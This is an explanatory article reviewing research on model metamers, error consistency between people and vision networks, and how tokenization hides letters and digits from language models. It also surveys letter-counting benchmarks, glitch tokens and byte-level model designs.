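Model metamers test whether a network ignores changes that are obvious to people, the reverse of what adversarial perturbations test. The name comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

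Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activity a at one stage.
2. They ran a picture of random noise through the same network and recorded its activity a′ at that stage.
3. They changed the noise picture step by step to reduce ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, the relative difference between the two activities.
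4. They kept the result only if the activities matched far better than those of two random photographs, and if the network gave both pictures the same label.

In these networks each stage depends only on the stages before it, so if the activity matches at one stage, it also matches at every later one. Any remaining difference between the two pictures is information the network has discarded by that stage. If the network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

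Feather and colleagues made metamers from ten image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. People's recognition declined for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the last stages. Many of the last-stage metamers looked like noise, although the network classified them just as it classified the photographs.

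The result was similar for sound. Two networks had learned to recognise spoken words, and participants listened to two-second clips and tried to pick the word in the middle of each from 793 possibilities. Metamers from the networks' late stages sounded like noise, and participants recognised far fewer words in them.

Image networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers, so learning with labels isn't the cause. Training on repainted pictures, which raises shape bias, did not make metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, for both images and sounds, while training with random noise of the same strength did not. But in every network tested, metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural pictures and sounds.

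Robustness itself does not seem to cause the benefit. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the metamers of the more robust ones were not significantly more recognisable. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but metamers were much more recognisable for the one that removed fine detail before shrinking its internal maps.

Failing this test does not necessarily mean that networks in general differ from people. Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across many networks and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised well were also the ones people recognised well. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. Each person's brain may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can make metamers for a brain without detailed access to its activity. Feather and colleagues argue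 that the networks' peculiarities are avoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them.

Because the metamers start as noise, they also keep any noise that the network ignores, as do the samples that Salvatore and colleagues used to measure the dimension of perceptual manifolds. The test is still valid, because the network treats the noisy picture and the photograph as nearly the same, but it reveals little about mistakes on the kinds of pictures a network normally receives.

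If metamers are hard to recognise because of the peculiarities of single networks, a metamer that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting a picture to match each of several networks in turn, over 40,000 steps. With four CNNs, even the late-stage metamers remained recognisable. Groups of ordinary transformers gave worse results, and groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified.

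These results support the explanation for CNNs, but Lukas and colleagues scored the pictures with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, not with human participants. In the 2023 experiments, recognition by networks predicted recognition by people well, so people would probably recognise the CNN metamers too.

### Error consistency

Metamers and adversarial perturbations are extreme cases, made with a particular network in mind. Error consistency compares people and networks on pictures that nobody has tailored to a network. It measures whether two observers get the same pictures right and wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define it as

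κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures.

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a network 70. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both are right on 62 pictures and both are wrong on 12, they agree on 74, and

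κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

In this example κ could not exceed 0.74, because the person is right on at least ten pictures that the network gets wrong. A low κ can therefore be partly due to a difference in accuracy. κ also does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives, so a person who calls a dog a cat and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing.

On the cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a similarly low κ with people, 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks made their mistakes on largely the same pictures despite their different designs. Across 16 CNNs, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings. On ordinary photographs,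 the more accurate networks were less consistent with people.

### Alignment as pictures become harder

Whether a network's errors resemble people's also depends on how difficult the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast by how much they lower people's accuracy. They transformed each accuracy p into log[p/(1 − p)] and computed

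Δ = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / s

where s is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. Different distortions with the same Δ are about equally hard for people, even if they look nothing alike. The researchers sorted 65 distortion settings into groups by this score and left out the hardest group, in which people were only guessing.

The researchers averaged error consistency with a second measure, how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both misclassify a picture. They then divided this average for a network paired with people by the average for people paired with each other.

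| Difficulty for people | Most aligned with people | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | Vision-language models and CNNs | Vision transformers |
| Very hard | Vision-language models and vision transformers | CNNs |

No model matched people as well as people matched each other. The vision transformers were often at least as accurate as the other networks on undistorted or lightly distorted pictures, but their errors on moderately hard pictures were the least like people's. CNNs did well on those pictures, but their error consistency with people fell to nearly zero under strong blur or noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that these distortions destroy the fine texture CNNs depend on, while vision transformers can still use the coarse structure.

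The ranking may not be due to design alone, because vision-language models also learn from different data. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell how much training contributes. Their group of vision transformers also included EfficientNet, a CNN. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, so the results don't show how the chat models of 2026 would rank. The human data are also limited, with only four participants for each distortion setting.

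## How tokenization hides letters from language models

People and networks received the same pixels in the picture experiments, but a language model doesn't receive the same text as a human reader. A tokenizer first replaces the letters with token numbers, using rules that engineers fix before training begins.

### Why language models use tokens

A language model needs a fixed list of the units it can take in and produce. Whole words make a poor list because new ones keep turning up. The German for "sewage treatment plant", for example, is a single compound that may never occur in the training text, although its parts do. Single letters solve that problem but split the text into many more units. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) compared these options on German text used to train a translation program, and counted how many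 units in a separate test text had never occurred in training.

| Unit | Length of the training text | Different units | Unknown units in the test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

Byte-pair encoding made the text only 12% longer than whole words did and left no unknown units. Single characters would have made it almost five times as long as byte-pair encoding did. A transformer compares units in pairs, so a passage with five times as many units takes much more computation, with about 25 times as many pairs to compare.

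### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Sennrich and colleagues adapted the method from a data-compression technique that Philip Gage published in 1994. Gage's program replaced the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with a single unused byte. The version for text merges letters:

1. Split every word of the training text into single letters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs within words.
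3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose a text contains "berry" five times, "ferry" three times, "err" twice and "her" once. The pair "e" and "r" occurs in all eleven words, so it merges first. (The example leaves out a mark that Sennrich and colleagues add to the end of each word.)

| Merge | Count | berry | ferry | err | her |
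|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | b e r r y | f e r r y | e r r | h e r |
| e + r | 11 | b er r y | f er r y | er r | h er |
| er + r | 10 | b err y | f err y | err | h er |
| err + y | 8 | b erry | f erry | err | h er |
| b + erry | 5 | berry | f erry | err | h er |

Four merges shorten the text from 49 letters to 15 tokens. The vocabulary now consists of the letters b, e, f, h, r and y and the four merged units. If these ten entries are numbered 1 to 10 in that order, "berry" becomes 10 and "ferry" becomes 3, 9. The words share four letters but no numbers, and the two r's of "berry" are no longer in the input.

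The tokenizer applies the same merges to words that weren't in the text. The word "herb" becomes h, er, b, or 4, 7, 1, so the tokenizer can still encode it. The typing error "bery" becomes b, er, y, or 1, 7, 6, and nothing in those numbers connects it to 10.

Many current tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters. As *Tokens & Embeddings / Tokenization* explains, this lets them encode any input, including emoji and every writing system.

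### How real tokenizers split words

The tokenizer chooses merges by frequency, so the pieces often don't match the meaningful parts of a word. A programming notebook from UNC Charlotte shows a tokenizer splitting "loyalest" into "lo", "y", "ale" and "st", while a person would probably split it into "loyal" and "est".

Splits also differ between tokenizers. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry" as the typical split of "strawberry", while GPT-4's tokenizer produces "str", "aw" and "berry". Llama 3's tokenizer can turn the whole word into one token, but it produces a separate token for each letter if the user types spaces between them.

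Just as a comma changed GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry", small changes to other words can alter their splits. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list these results from a GPT tokenizer:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" at the start of a text | d, ictionary |
| "dictionary" after a space | dictionary (with its space) |
| "dictionaries" at the start of a text | d, iction, aries |
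| "dictionaries" after a space | diction (with its space), aries |
| "dicionary", a typing error | d, icion, ary |

The first two rows share no tokens, although a reader would hardly notice the space. Capitals matter too. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-2's tokenizer assigns the number 464 to "The" and 262 to "the" with a space before it.

### From a number to an embedding

Looking up a token's embedding x means selecting one row of a table:

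x = E[i]

where i is the token's number and E is a table with one row per token. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Tokenization" into 30,642 and 1,634, according to *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), so the model looks up those two rows. For a vocabulary of 50,256 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers, the table holds about 38.6 million numbers.

Because the token numbers are arbitrary, whatever the model learns about a token's letters must come from the text around that token.

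### How a model can learn spelling indirectly

Models can learn spelling most directly from spelled-out text. If "berry" often occurs near "b e r r y", a model can learn the link between that one token and a sequence of five others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* points out that a model gains little from knowing what the single-letter token "e" means, because it needs to learn how many e's are in the separate token "strawberry".

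Language models can also learn about spelling from misspellings and from the different ways a word is split into tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word such as "dictionary", with all its forms and misspellings, would be split into tokens in over 200 different ways in one large sample of text. A model could learn separately that each of these splits means nearly the same thing, but learning how the tokens are spelled would let it handle them all, including new ones.

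To test this idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some words split in unusual ways, such as "schematics" into "schema" and "tics" instead of "sche", "mat" and "ics". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's embeddings or internal activity, to detect whether a token contained a given letter. The probe scored 63.2 with ordinary splits and 66.0 when 5% of words were split randomly, compared with about 50 for guessing. When 50% of words were split randomly, the score fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely in the small training text. The effect is in the expected direction but small, and the experiment did not use a full language model.

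A word's part of speech also helps predict its letters. About 12% of English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs. If an embedding indicates that a token is an adverb, a probe can guess that it contains a "y" without any other information about its spelling.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) separated several of these sources by training small language models on altered text. When the models were trained on ordinary web text, a probe correctly predicted whether a token contained a given letter 66.7% of the time. Sato and Sasano then replaced each token's spelling with a random string, always using the same string for the same token. The sentences kept their grammar and meaning, but tokens with similar spellings no longer tended to have similar meanings, and the probe's accuracy fell to 53.8%.

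In another version, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. The probe still got 58.2% right, although there should have been nothing left to learn, because the tokenizer itself leaves traces of the letters. In the toy vocabulary above, "r" can never follow "er" within a word, because the tokenizer would have merged them into "err". A model can learn from such gaps which tokens begin or end with certain letters. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a specially designed tokenizer. The probe got 62.4% right, but only 50.1% when they removed the gaps by swapping tokens at random.

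English spelling rules also help models learn which letters a token contains. With a tokenizer that cut words every three letters, as in "ent", "erp", "ris", "e", the probe was right 80.3% of the time for later pieces of a word and 50.1%, about chance, for first pieces. Sato and Sasano reason that each piece limits which letters can come next. The result for first pieces is odd, since the piece after should limit their letters too. The models tested were far smaller than a chat model, and larger ones may rely more on other sources, such as word lists and spelling lessons.

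### Early searches for letters in embeddings

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) asked whether a token's embedding alone is enough to spell it. They trained a small network to write out the letters of 32,000 tokens from their embeddings and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from the embeddings of the language model RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% from those of a version of GPT-2. With random vectors in place of the embeddings, it spelled none perfectly.

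Some of this success came from related words, since a network that has learned to spell "dog" has little more to learn to spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed related words and other similar tokens from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model the spelling of its tokens before its main training. This hardly affected how well it learned to predict missing words. After 1,000 training steps, its error was within 0.01 of that of an identical model without the spelling training. Knowing every token's spelling therefore seems to help little with the task models are ordinarily trained on, which may be why they learn spelling only partly.

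Kaushal and Mahowald's yes-or-no probe gave higher scores, including 93.7 for the model GPT-J. Sato and Sasano say that this figure applies only to the letter "z", and their own average over the whole alphabet was 88.0%. They also noticed that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well by estimating length. When they matched token lengths, the scores were 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for the older model BERT. These are still well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the probe tests only whether a token contains a letter, not where the letter appears.

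### Spelling in four larger models

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied letter positions in four models of about 7 billion parameters: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. They used only single tokens that were words or word fragments of at least five lowercase letters, so splits between tokens could not reveal any letters.

Each prompt contained three worked examples, such as "hello" followed by its letters separated by spaces, and then a new token to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of tokens perfectly and Amber 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy declined for later letters.

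To find out where the letters came from, Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe for each of the first five letter positions. Given only the embedding, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time for every model except Amber, for which accuracy was much lower. Accuracy fell steadily for later positions, dropping further below the models' own spelling accuracy.

They then applied the same kind of probe to the models' internal layers during spelling. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, the probe read a layer's activity just after the model had processed "t o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B, before becoming almost perfect near the last layer.

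The near-perfect scores at the end are expected, because the model is about to write that letter. The position of the sharp rise is more informative. In three of the four models, it coincided with the layer that drew most heavily on the original token, which fits the idea that the model looks up the letters there. But the earlier letters were also available to the probe, and "n" is easy to predict after "t o k e".

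Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings don't fully encode spelling and that later layers reconstruct it. The embedding is the only part of the input that identifies the token being spelled, so later layers may use it to look up letters stored in their own weights. But a probe's failure to find the letters in the embedding doesn't prove they are missing, since a better probe or more training examples might have found them.

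### When the count is readable but the answer is wrong

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families encode how many times a letter occurs in a word. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers. They were less accurate at the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer. The models' own answers were barely more accurate than guessing among 1, 2 and 3. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

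This can be consistent with the finding that embeddings reveal little beyond the first letter, because the two studies tested different things. Counting letters doesn't require knowing their order, and Datta and colleagues mostly probed activity inside the model rather than the embeddings alone.

Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct count. They converted the activity at each layer into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. In Qwen2.5-3B, three parts of the last two layers widened the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points.

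However, they measured this only on questions that the model had got wrong. The wrong answer must end up ahead in those cases, so a gap between the two answers has to appear somewhere in the model. They got stronger evidence by copying activity from a run with the right word or letter into a run with a different one. Copying the activity of one component in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely. Even so, "suppression" may be too strong a word, because the model could be defaulting to "1" when little information about the count reaches the end of the question.

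Models can track characters well in other tasks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and computer code. The model must calculate how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit, although it receives only token numbers.

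The model's embeddings encode the length of each token, and its first two layers combine these lengths into a running count of characters. A probe could read this count with a typical error of about five characters. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for one count with the average activity for another, the model's decision to break the line changed accordingly. The count therefore affects the model's behaviour, which a probe alone can't show.

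Line breaks are common in training text, so the model is often trained to predict them. Questions about the number of r's in a word are presumably much rarer. Predicting line breaks also requires only the length of each token, so success at it does not show that the model has a complete spelling for each one.

### A difference that engineers chose

A CNN acquires its preference for shape or texture during training, whereas a tokenizer replaces the letters with tokens before training starts. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes how the tokenizer first converts the whole training text, and engineers then fit the model to the resulting tokens.

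Anyone with a model's tokenizer can run it and see exactly which tokens a word becomes, whereas researchers needed specially made pictures to discover texture bias. But companies don't always promptly disclose which tokenizer a model uses. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had not confirmed which one GPT-6 uses. In an outside test, seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 all gave the same count of 44,794 tokens, so they probably share a tokenizer.

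The conversion can be reversed with the tokenizer's vocabulary list, which pairs 10 with "berry". The same list turns the model's output back into readable text. The model never receives this list as part of its input, so inspecting the tokenizer shows what information the model lacks at the start. Only experiments can show how much of that information the model has learned to recover.

### A fair comparison with reading

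People also read in chunks. Practised readers recognise familiar words quickly and can overlook a missing or doubled letter. But the letters remain on the page, so a reader who needs to count them can look again. *CUTE* (2024), which tests how well language models handle the characters in their tokens, includes tasks that its designers expected people to find easy for this reason.

A person who hears a word rather than reads it is in a position closer to the model's. Someone asked aloud how many r's are in "strawberry" has to remember the spelling, and may get a rarer word wrong. People can write the word down and count, and a model can do something similar by spelling it out first, because the letters it writes return to its input as separate tokens.

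## Errors with letters and numbers, and methods that reduce them

The number of r's in "strawberry" became a widely discussed question in mid-2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, recalls that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. The next generation was inconsistent, with one experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 answering "two" and another "three", according to Language Log's *AI counting again*. In the Google developer forum thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user added a fourth r to the word, and all four Gemini 2.0 models tested still answered "three".

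By November 2025, the leading models could usually count the r's in "strawberry", but Rabe and colleagues easily misled ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with variants of the question, such as misspellings and made-up words. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 counted only two r's in "strawberry", while six other chatbots counted three. In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could now answer the question. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026), GPT-5.5 then counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. This suggests that some of the improvement was specific to "strawberry". Rabe and colleagues had already seen signs in January that developers were training models on that question.

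These reports describe single conversations, so they don't give error rates. They can also mislead readers about which model failed. In a video from September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, although it has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the voice mode named GPT-6 as its model, but an OpenAI employee said it was running an older one.

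*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with a score that Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, puts at just over 92%. These scores cover the whole exam, including arithmetic and logic, but 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had failed in mid-2026, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general.

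The best recent figures on harder letter tasks are for smaller models with public weights. In October 2026 Larni and colleagues tested models of 2 to 32 billion parameters with four worked examples in each prompt. Most of the larger ones scored at least 90% at counting the characters in a word, finding a given letter or recognising a palindrome. They did much worse at edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one word into another. GPT-OSS-20B scored 89%, but no other model scored above 43%. No model scored above 6.75% at copying out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words. A short program can do all of these tasks exactly, so a chat model that can run code could avoid these errors by writing one.

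### Counting letters and finding their positions

*CharBench* (2025) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Its questions use 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. The models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
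| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Counting how often one letter occurs in a word, as in the strawberry task, was the easiest of the four tasks. *CharBench* examined what made it harder by correlating correct answers with properties of each word. The average correlation with the true count was −0.31, so models did worse when the letter occurred more often. The correlation with the word's length was −0.21, and with its number of tokens only −0.05.

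Tokenization mattered more when the task was to find a letter's position. GPT-4o's accuracy depended most on the length of the token containing the letter, and it fell as tokens got longer (correlations of about −0.25). This makes sense if a model represents roughly where each token starts but represents the order of the letters inside it only vaguely.

The counting result is evidence against the idea that models miscount because a tokenizer has split a word awkwardly, but it doesn't show that tokenization is harmless, because the models received every word in the test as tokens. The r's in "strawberry" are hidden whether the word is one token or three. To measure the full effect of tokenization, an experiment would have to compare how well models count letters when the letters are hidden inside tokens and when they are visible.

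The correlation with the true count may also have a simple explanation. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that tends to answer "1" will usually be right and will fail when the count is higher. *CharBench* did find that models tended to undercount. Mistral-7B, the smallest open model in the test, scored 71.7% on counting but only about 21% and 16% on positions. The models that Datta and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when the answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, even after training to follow instructions (about 40%). The two studies used different models and prompts, but a tendency to answer "1" may explain much of the high scores on unbalanced questions.

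Larni and colleagues found evidence that tokenization does affect counting all the characters in a word. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, so length can't explain the results. Random strings are unfamiliar, but a tokenizer cuts them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Across all their tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. In one error on an English word, Gemma4-31B received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared", and counted 11 letters instead of 10.

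### Hidden letters and weak counting

Models also miscount things that tokenization doesn't hide. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, gave more than 100 model variants lists such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. They made the lists longer until the answers became unreliable. Every model had a limit far below the length of text it could accept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted exactly up to its limit and then jumped to numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning at length before answering used many more tokens but hardly raised the limit, and sometimes lowered it.

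This weakness is unlikely to explain the strawberry error. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, made its first mistake at 27 items, so this limit would not stop it from counting to three. Finding the r's in a word is a little harder than counting identical items, because the model has to ignore the other letters. But the main obstacle in a short word is probably identifying the letters, though keeping count may be the main obstacle in a long passage.

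Models store a good deal of information about letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 16 open models, about 70% of the information a probe could extract about a word's letters was already in the embeddings. Tokenization is therefore not the whole cause of letter errors. It removes the letters from the input, but the model then has to recover them, pick out the right ones and count them, and it can make an error at any of these steps.

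### Why spelling a word out helps

Writing "s t r a w b e r r y" before answering separates these steps. The model recovers one letter at a time, which many models do well. With the letters back in its input, it can then keep a running total:

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At each position, the model only has to compare one letter with "r" and add 0 or 1 to the last total. Without the written steps, it has to do all of this in a single pass through its layers.

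A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, an undated poll of 11 models, reports that Llama 4 Scout wrote out all ten letters in order and still answered "two". ChatGPT's voice mode did the same with "seventeen". Neither model wrote a running total, so although the letters were spelled out, the counting still happened in one step.

Larger tests also show mixed results. Larni and colleagues found that models counted the characters in English words of six or more tokens with 46% accuracy without step-by-step reasoning and 75% with it, although the two figures come from partly different sets of models. On palindromes, however, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 95.2% to 88.6%. With reasoning on, the model more often rejected real palindromes.

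### How the grouping of digits affects arithmetic

Tokenizers group digits as well as letters. Some give every digit its own token, while GPT-4's cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. People group digits from the right, so that each group covers the same place values in every number. The difference matters in a sum such as 7415238 + 6203451:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
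|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 741 523 8 | 620 345 1 | 136 186 89 |
| From the right | 7 415 238 | 6 203 451 | 13 618 689 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 238 + 451 = 689, 415 + 203 = 618, and 7 + 6 = 13. When they are grouped from the left, the answer's extra digit shifts its groups by one place, so no group of the answer is the sum of the groups above it.

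Singh and Strouse (2024) tested the effect in *Tokenization counts*. They put commas into the numbers, as in "7,415,238", which forces the tokenizer to group the digits from the right. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at adding seven- to nine-digit numbers from about 76% to about 98%. With the usual grouping, most errors occurred when the answer had more digits than the numbers being added, as expected if misalignment causes them. Commas would not have helped this much if the model simply could not add.

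The gap was smaller for more capable models, so these figures don't describe the models of 2026. Singh and Strouse also found that a model could rewrite the numbers with commas before adding them. This works the same way as spelling out a word, since the model converts its input into more useful tokens before doing the task.

### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A tokenizer can also contain tokens that the model never properly learned. Engineers choose the vocabulary by counting how often pieces of text occur in one collection, and they may then train the model on a different or more carefully filtered one. A string that was common in the first collection and almost absent from the second gets a token, but training hardly changes that token's embedding from its random starting values.

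Rumbelow and Watkins described the results in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a frequent poster in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, and it had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat the name, it replied "distribute". Such tokens became known as glitch tokens, and others led to evasions, insults or unrelated words.

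Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically. They looked for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of known unused tokens, then checked these candidates by asking the model to repeat them. They found under-trained tokens in every family of models they examined, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Developers can remove these tokens or split the strings into more common pieces.

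A person can copy an unfamiliar name letter by letter, but a model can't if the tokenizer turns the whole name into a single number that rarely or never appeared in its training data. The model could easily repeat the same name if the tokenizer had split it into common pieces. These "glitch tokens" are therefore a clearer case of lost information than "strawberry", whose spelling a model has had many chances to learn.

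### The same text in unusual tokens

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. In the small vocabulary from the previous section, "berry" is normally token 10, but the same letters could also be split into tokens 1, 9 ("b" and "erry") or 1, 2, 5, 5, 6 (one token per letter). When a model is trained on the normal split, its training data may not include the others.

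*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks using such unusual splits. The best model kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the splits were random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Models trained to follow instructions did much better than models trained only to predict text. The text-prediction models also seemed to recover the meaning, but they treated the odd splits like spelling mistakes and continued with more garbled text.

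So models can recover most of what a text says from tokens they have rarely seen in that arrangement. This is hard to explain unless they have learned how tokens relate to the letters inside them. A trained model can therefore read text that is split differently from its tokenizer's usual output, and sometimes a different split works better. Using one character per token improved results on string manipulation and code by up to 14 percentage points, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33 points. Splitting all text into characters would produce several times as many tokens, so this method suits particular tasks better than general use.

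### Adding spelling to the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues propose giving the model the spelling of each token directly. Their "spelling bee" embedding for a token t is

e(t) = ½ · [ e_token(t) + (1/α) · Σ_i R_i e_byte(b_i) ]

The first term is the ordinary embedding. The sum runs over the token's first 16 bytes, which for plain English are its first 16 characters. Each byte b_i has its own embedding, R_i rotates that embedding by an amount that depends on the byte's position, and α keeps the two terms at a similar size. The rotation lets the model distinguish "tar" from "rat". The input contains no more tokens than before, so the extra computation is negligible.

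They trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order, with and without the added spelling. The largest had about 800 million parameters. It gave these results on 5,000 spelling questions:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling bee embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

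Counting improved most, but even the model with the spelling in its input still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong. On the last task, both models wrote the word forwards. Giving a small model the letters evidently doesn't teach it how to use them.

The models also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as 8% more computing power would have achieved. Spelling may not be the main reason. The correct spellings lowered the error from 2.912 to 2.897, but when Rabe and colleagues shuffled the table so that each token got another token's spelling, the error still fell to 2.901, about three quarters of the same improvement. The gain in counting is better evidence that the spelling itself helps. Nobody has shown whether either benefit would persist in a model hundreds of times larger, and Rabe and colleagues have not tried adding the spellings to a model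 that is already trained.

### Models that read bytes or learn their own chunks

A model can also process the bytes of the text directly, without a tokenizer. As with single characters, the main drawback is a much longer input, since an English token covers about four bytes on average. Newer designs avoid most of this problem by processing the bytes with small networks and passing only groups of bytes to a large one.

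The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups bytes by how predictable they are. A small language model estimates the probability of each possible next byte, and a new group, called a patch, begins wherever the next byte is highly uncertain. The start of a word is often harder to predict than its ending, so the patches resemble words or parts of words. A small encoder turns each patch into an embedding, the large transformer processes the embeddings, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. Because the encoder and decoder work with every byte, the model has access to the individual letters in a patch, which it would not have with a token.

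Pagnoni and colleagues trained versions of the byte model with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 4 trillion bytes. These performed about as well as models that used the Llama 3 tokenizer and the same amount of training computation, and longer patches could cut the computation needed to run the model by up to half. On *CUTE*, the test of how well models handle characters, the byte model scored 54.1%, compared with 27.5% for a similar model that used tokens and 20.0% for Llama 3.1, which had trained on about 16 times as much data.

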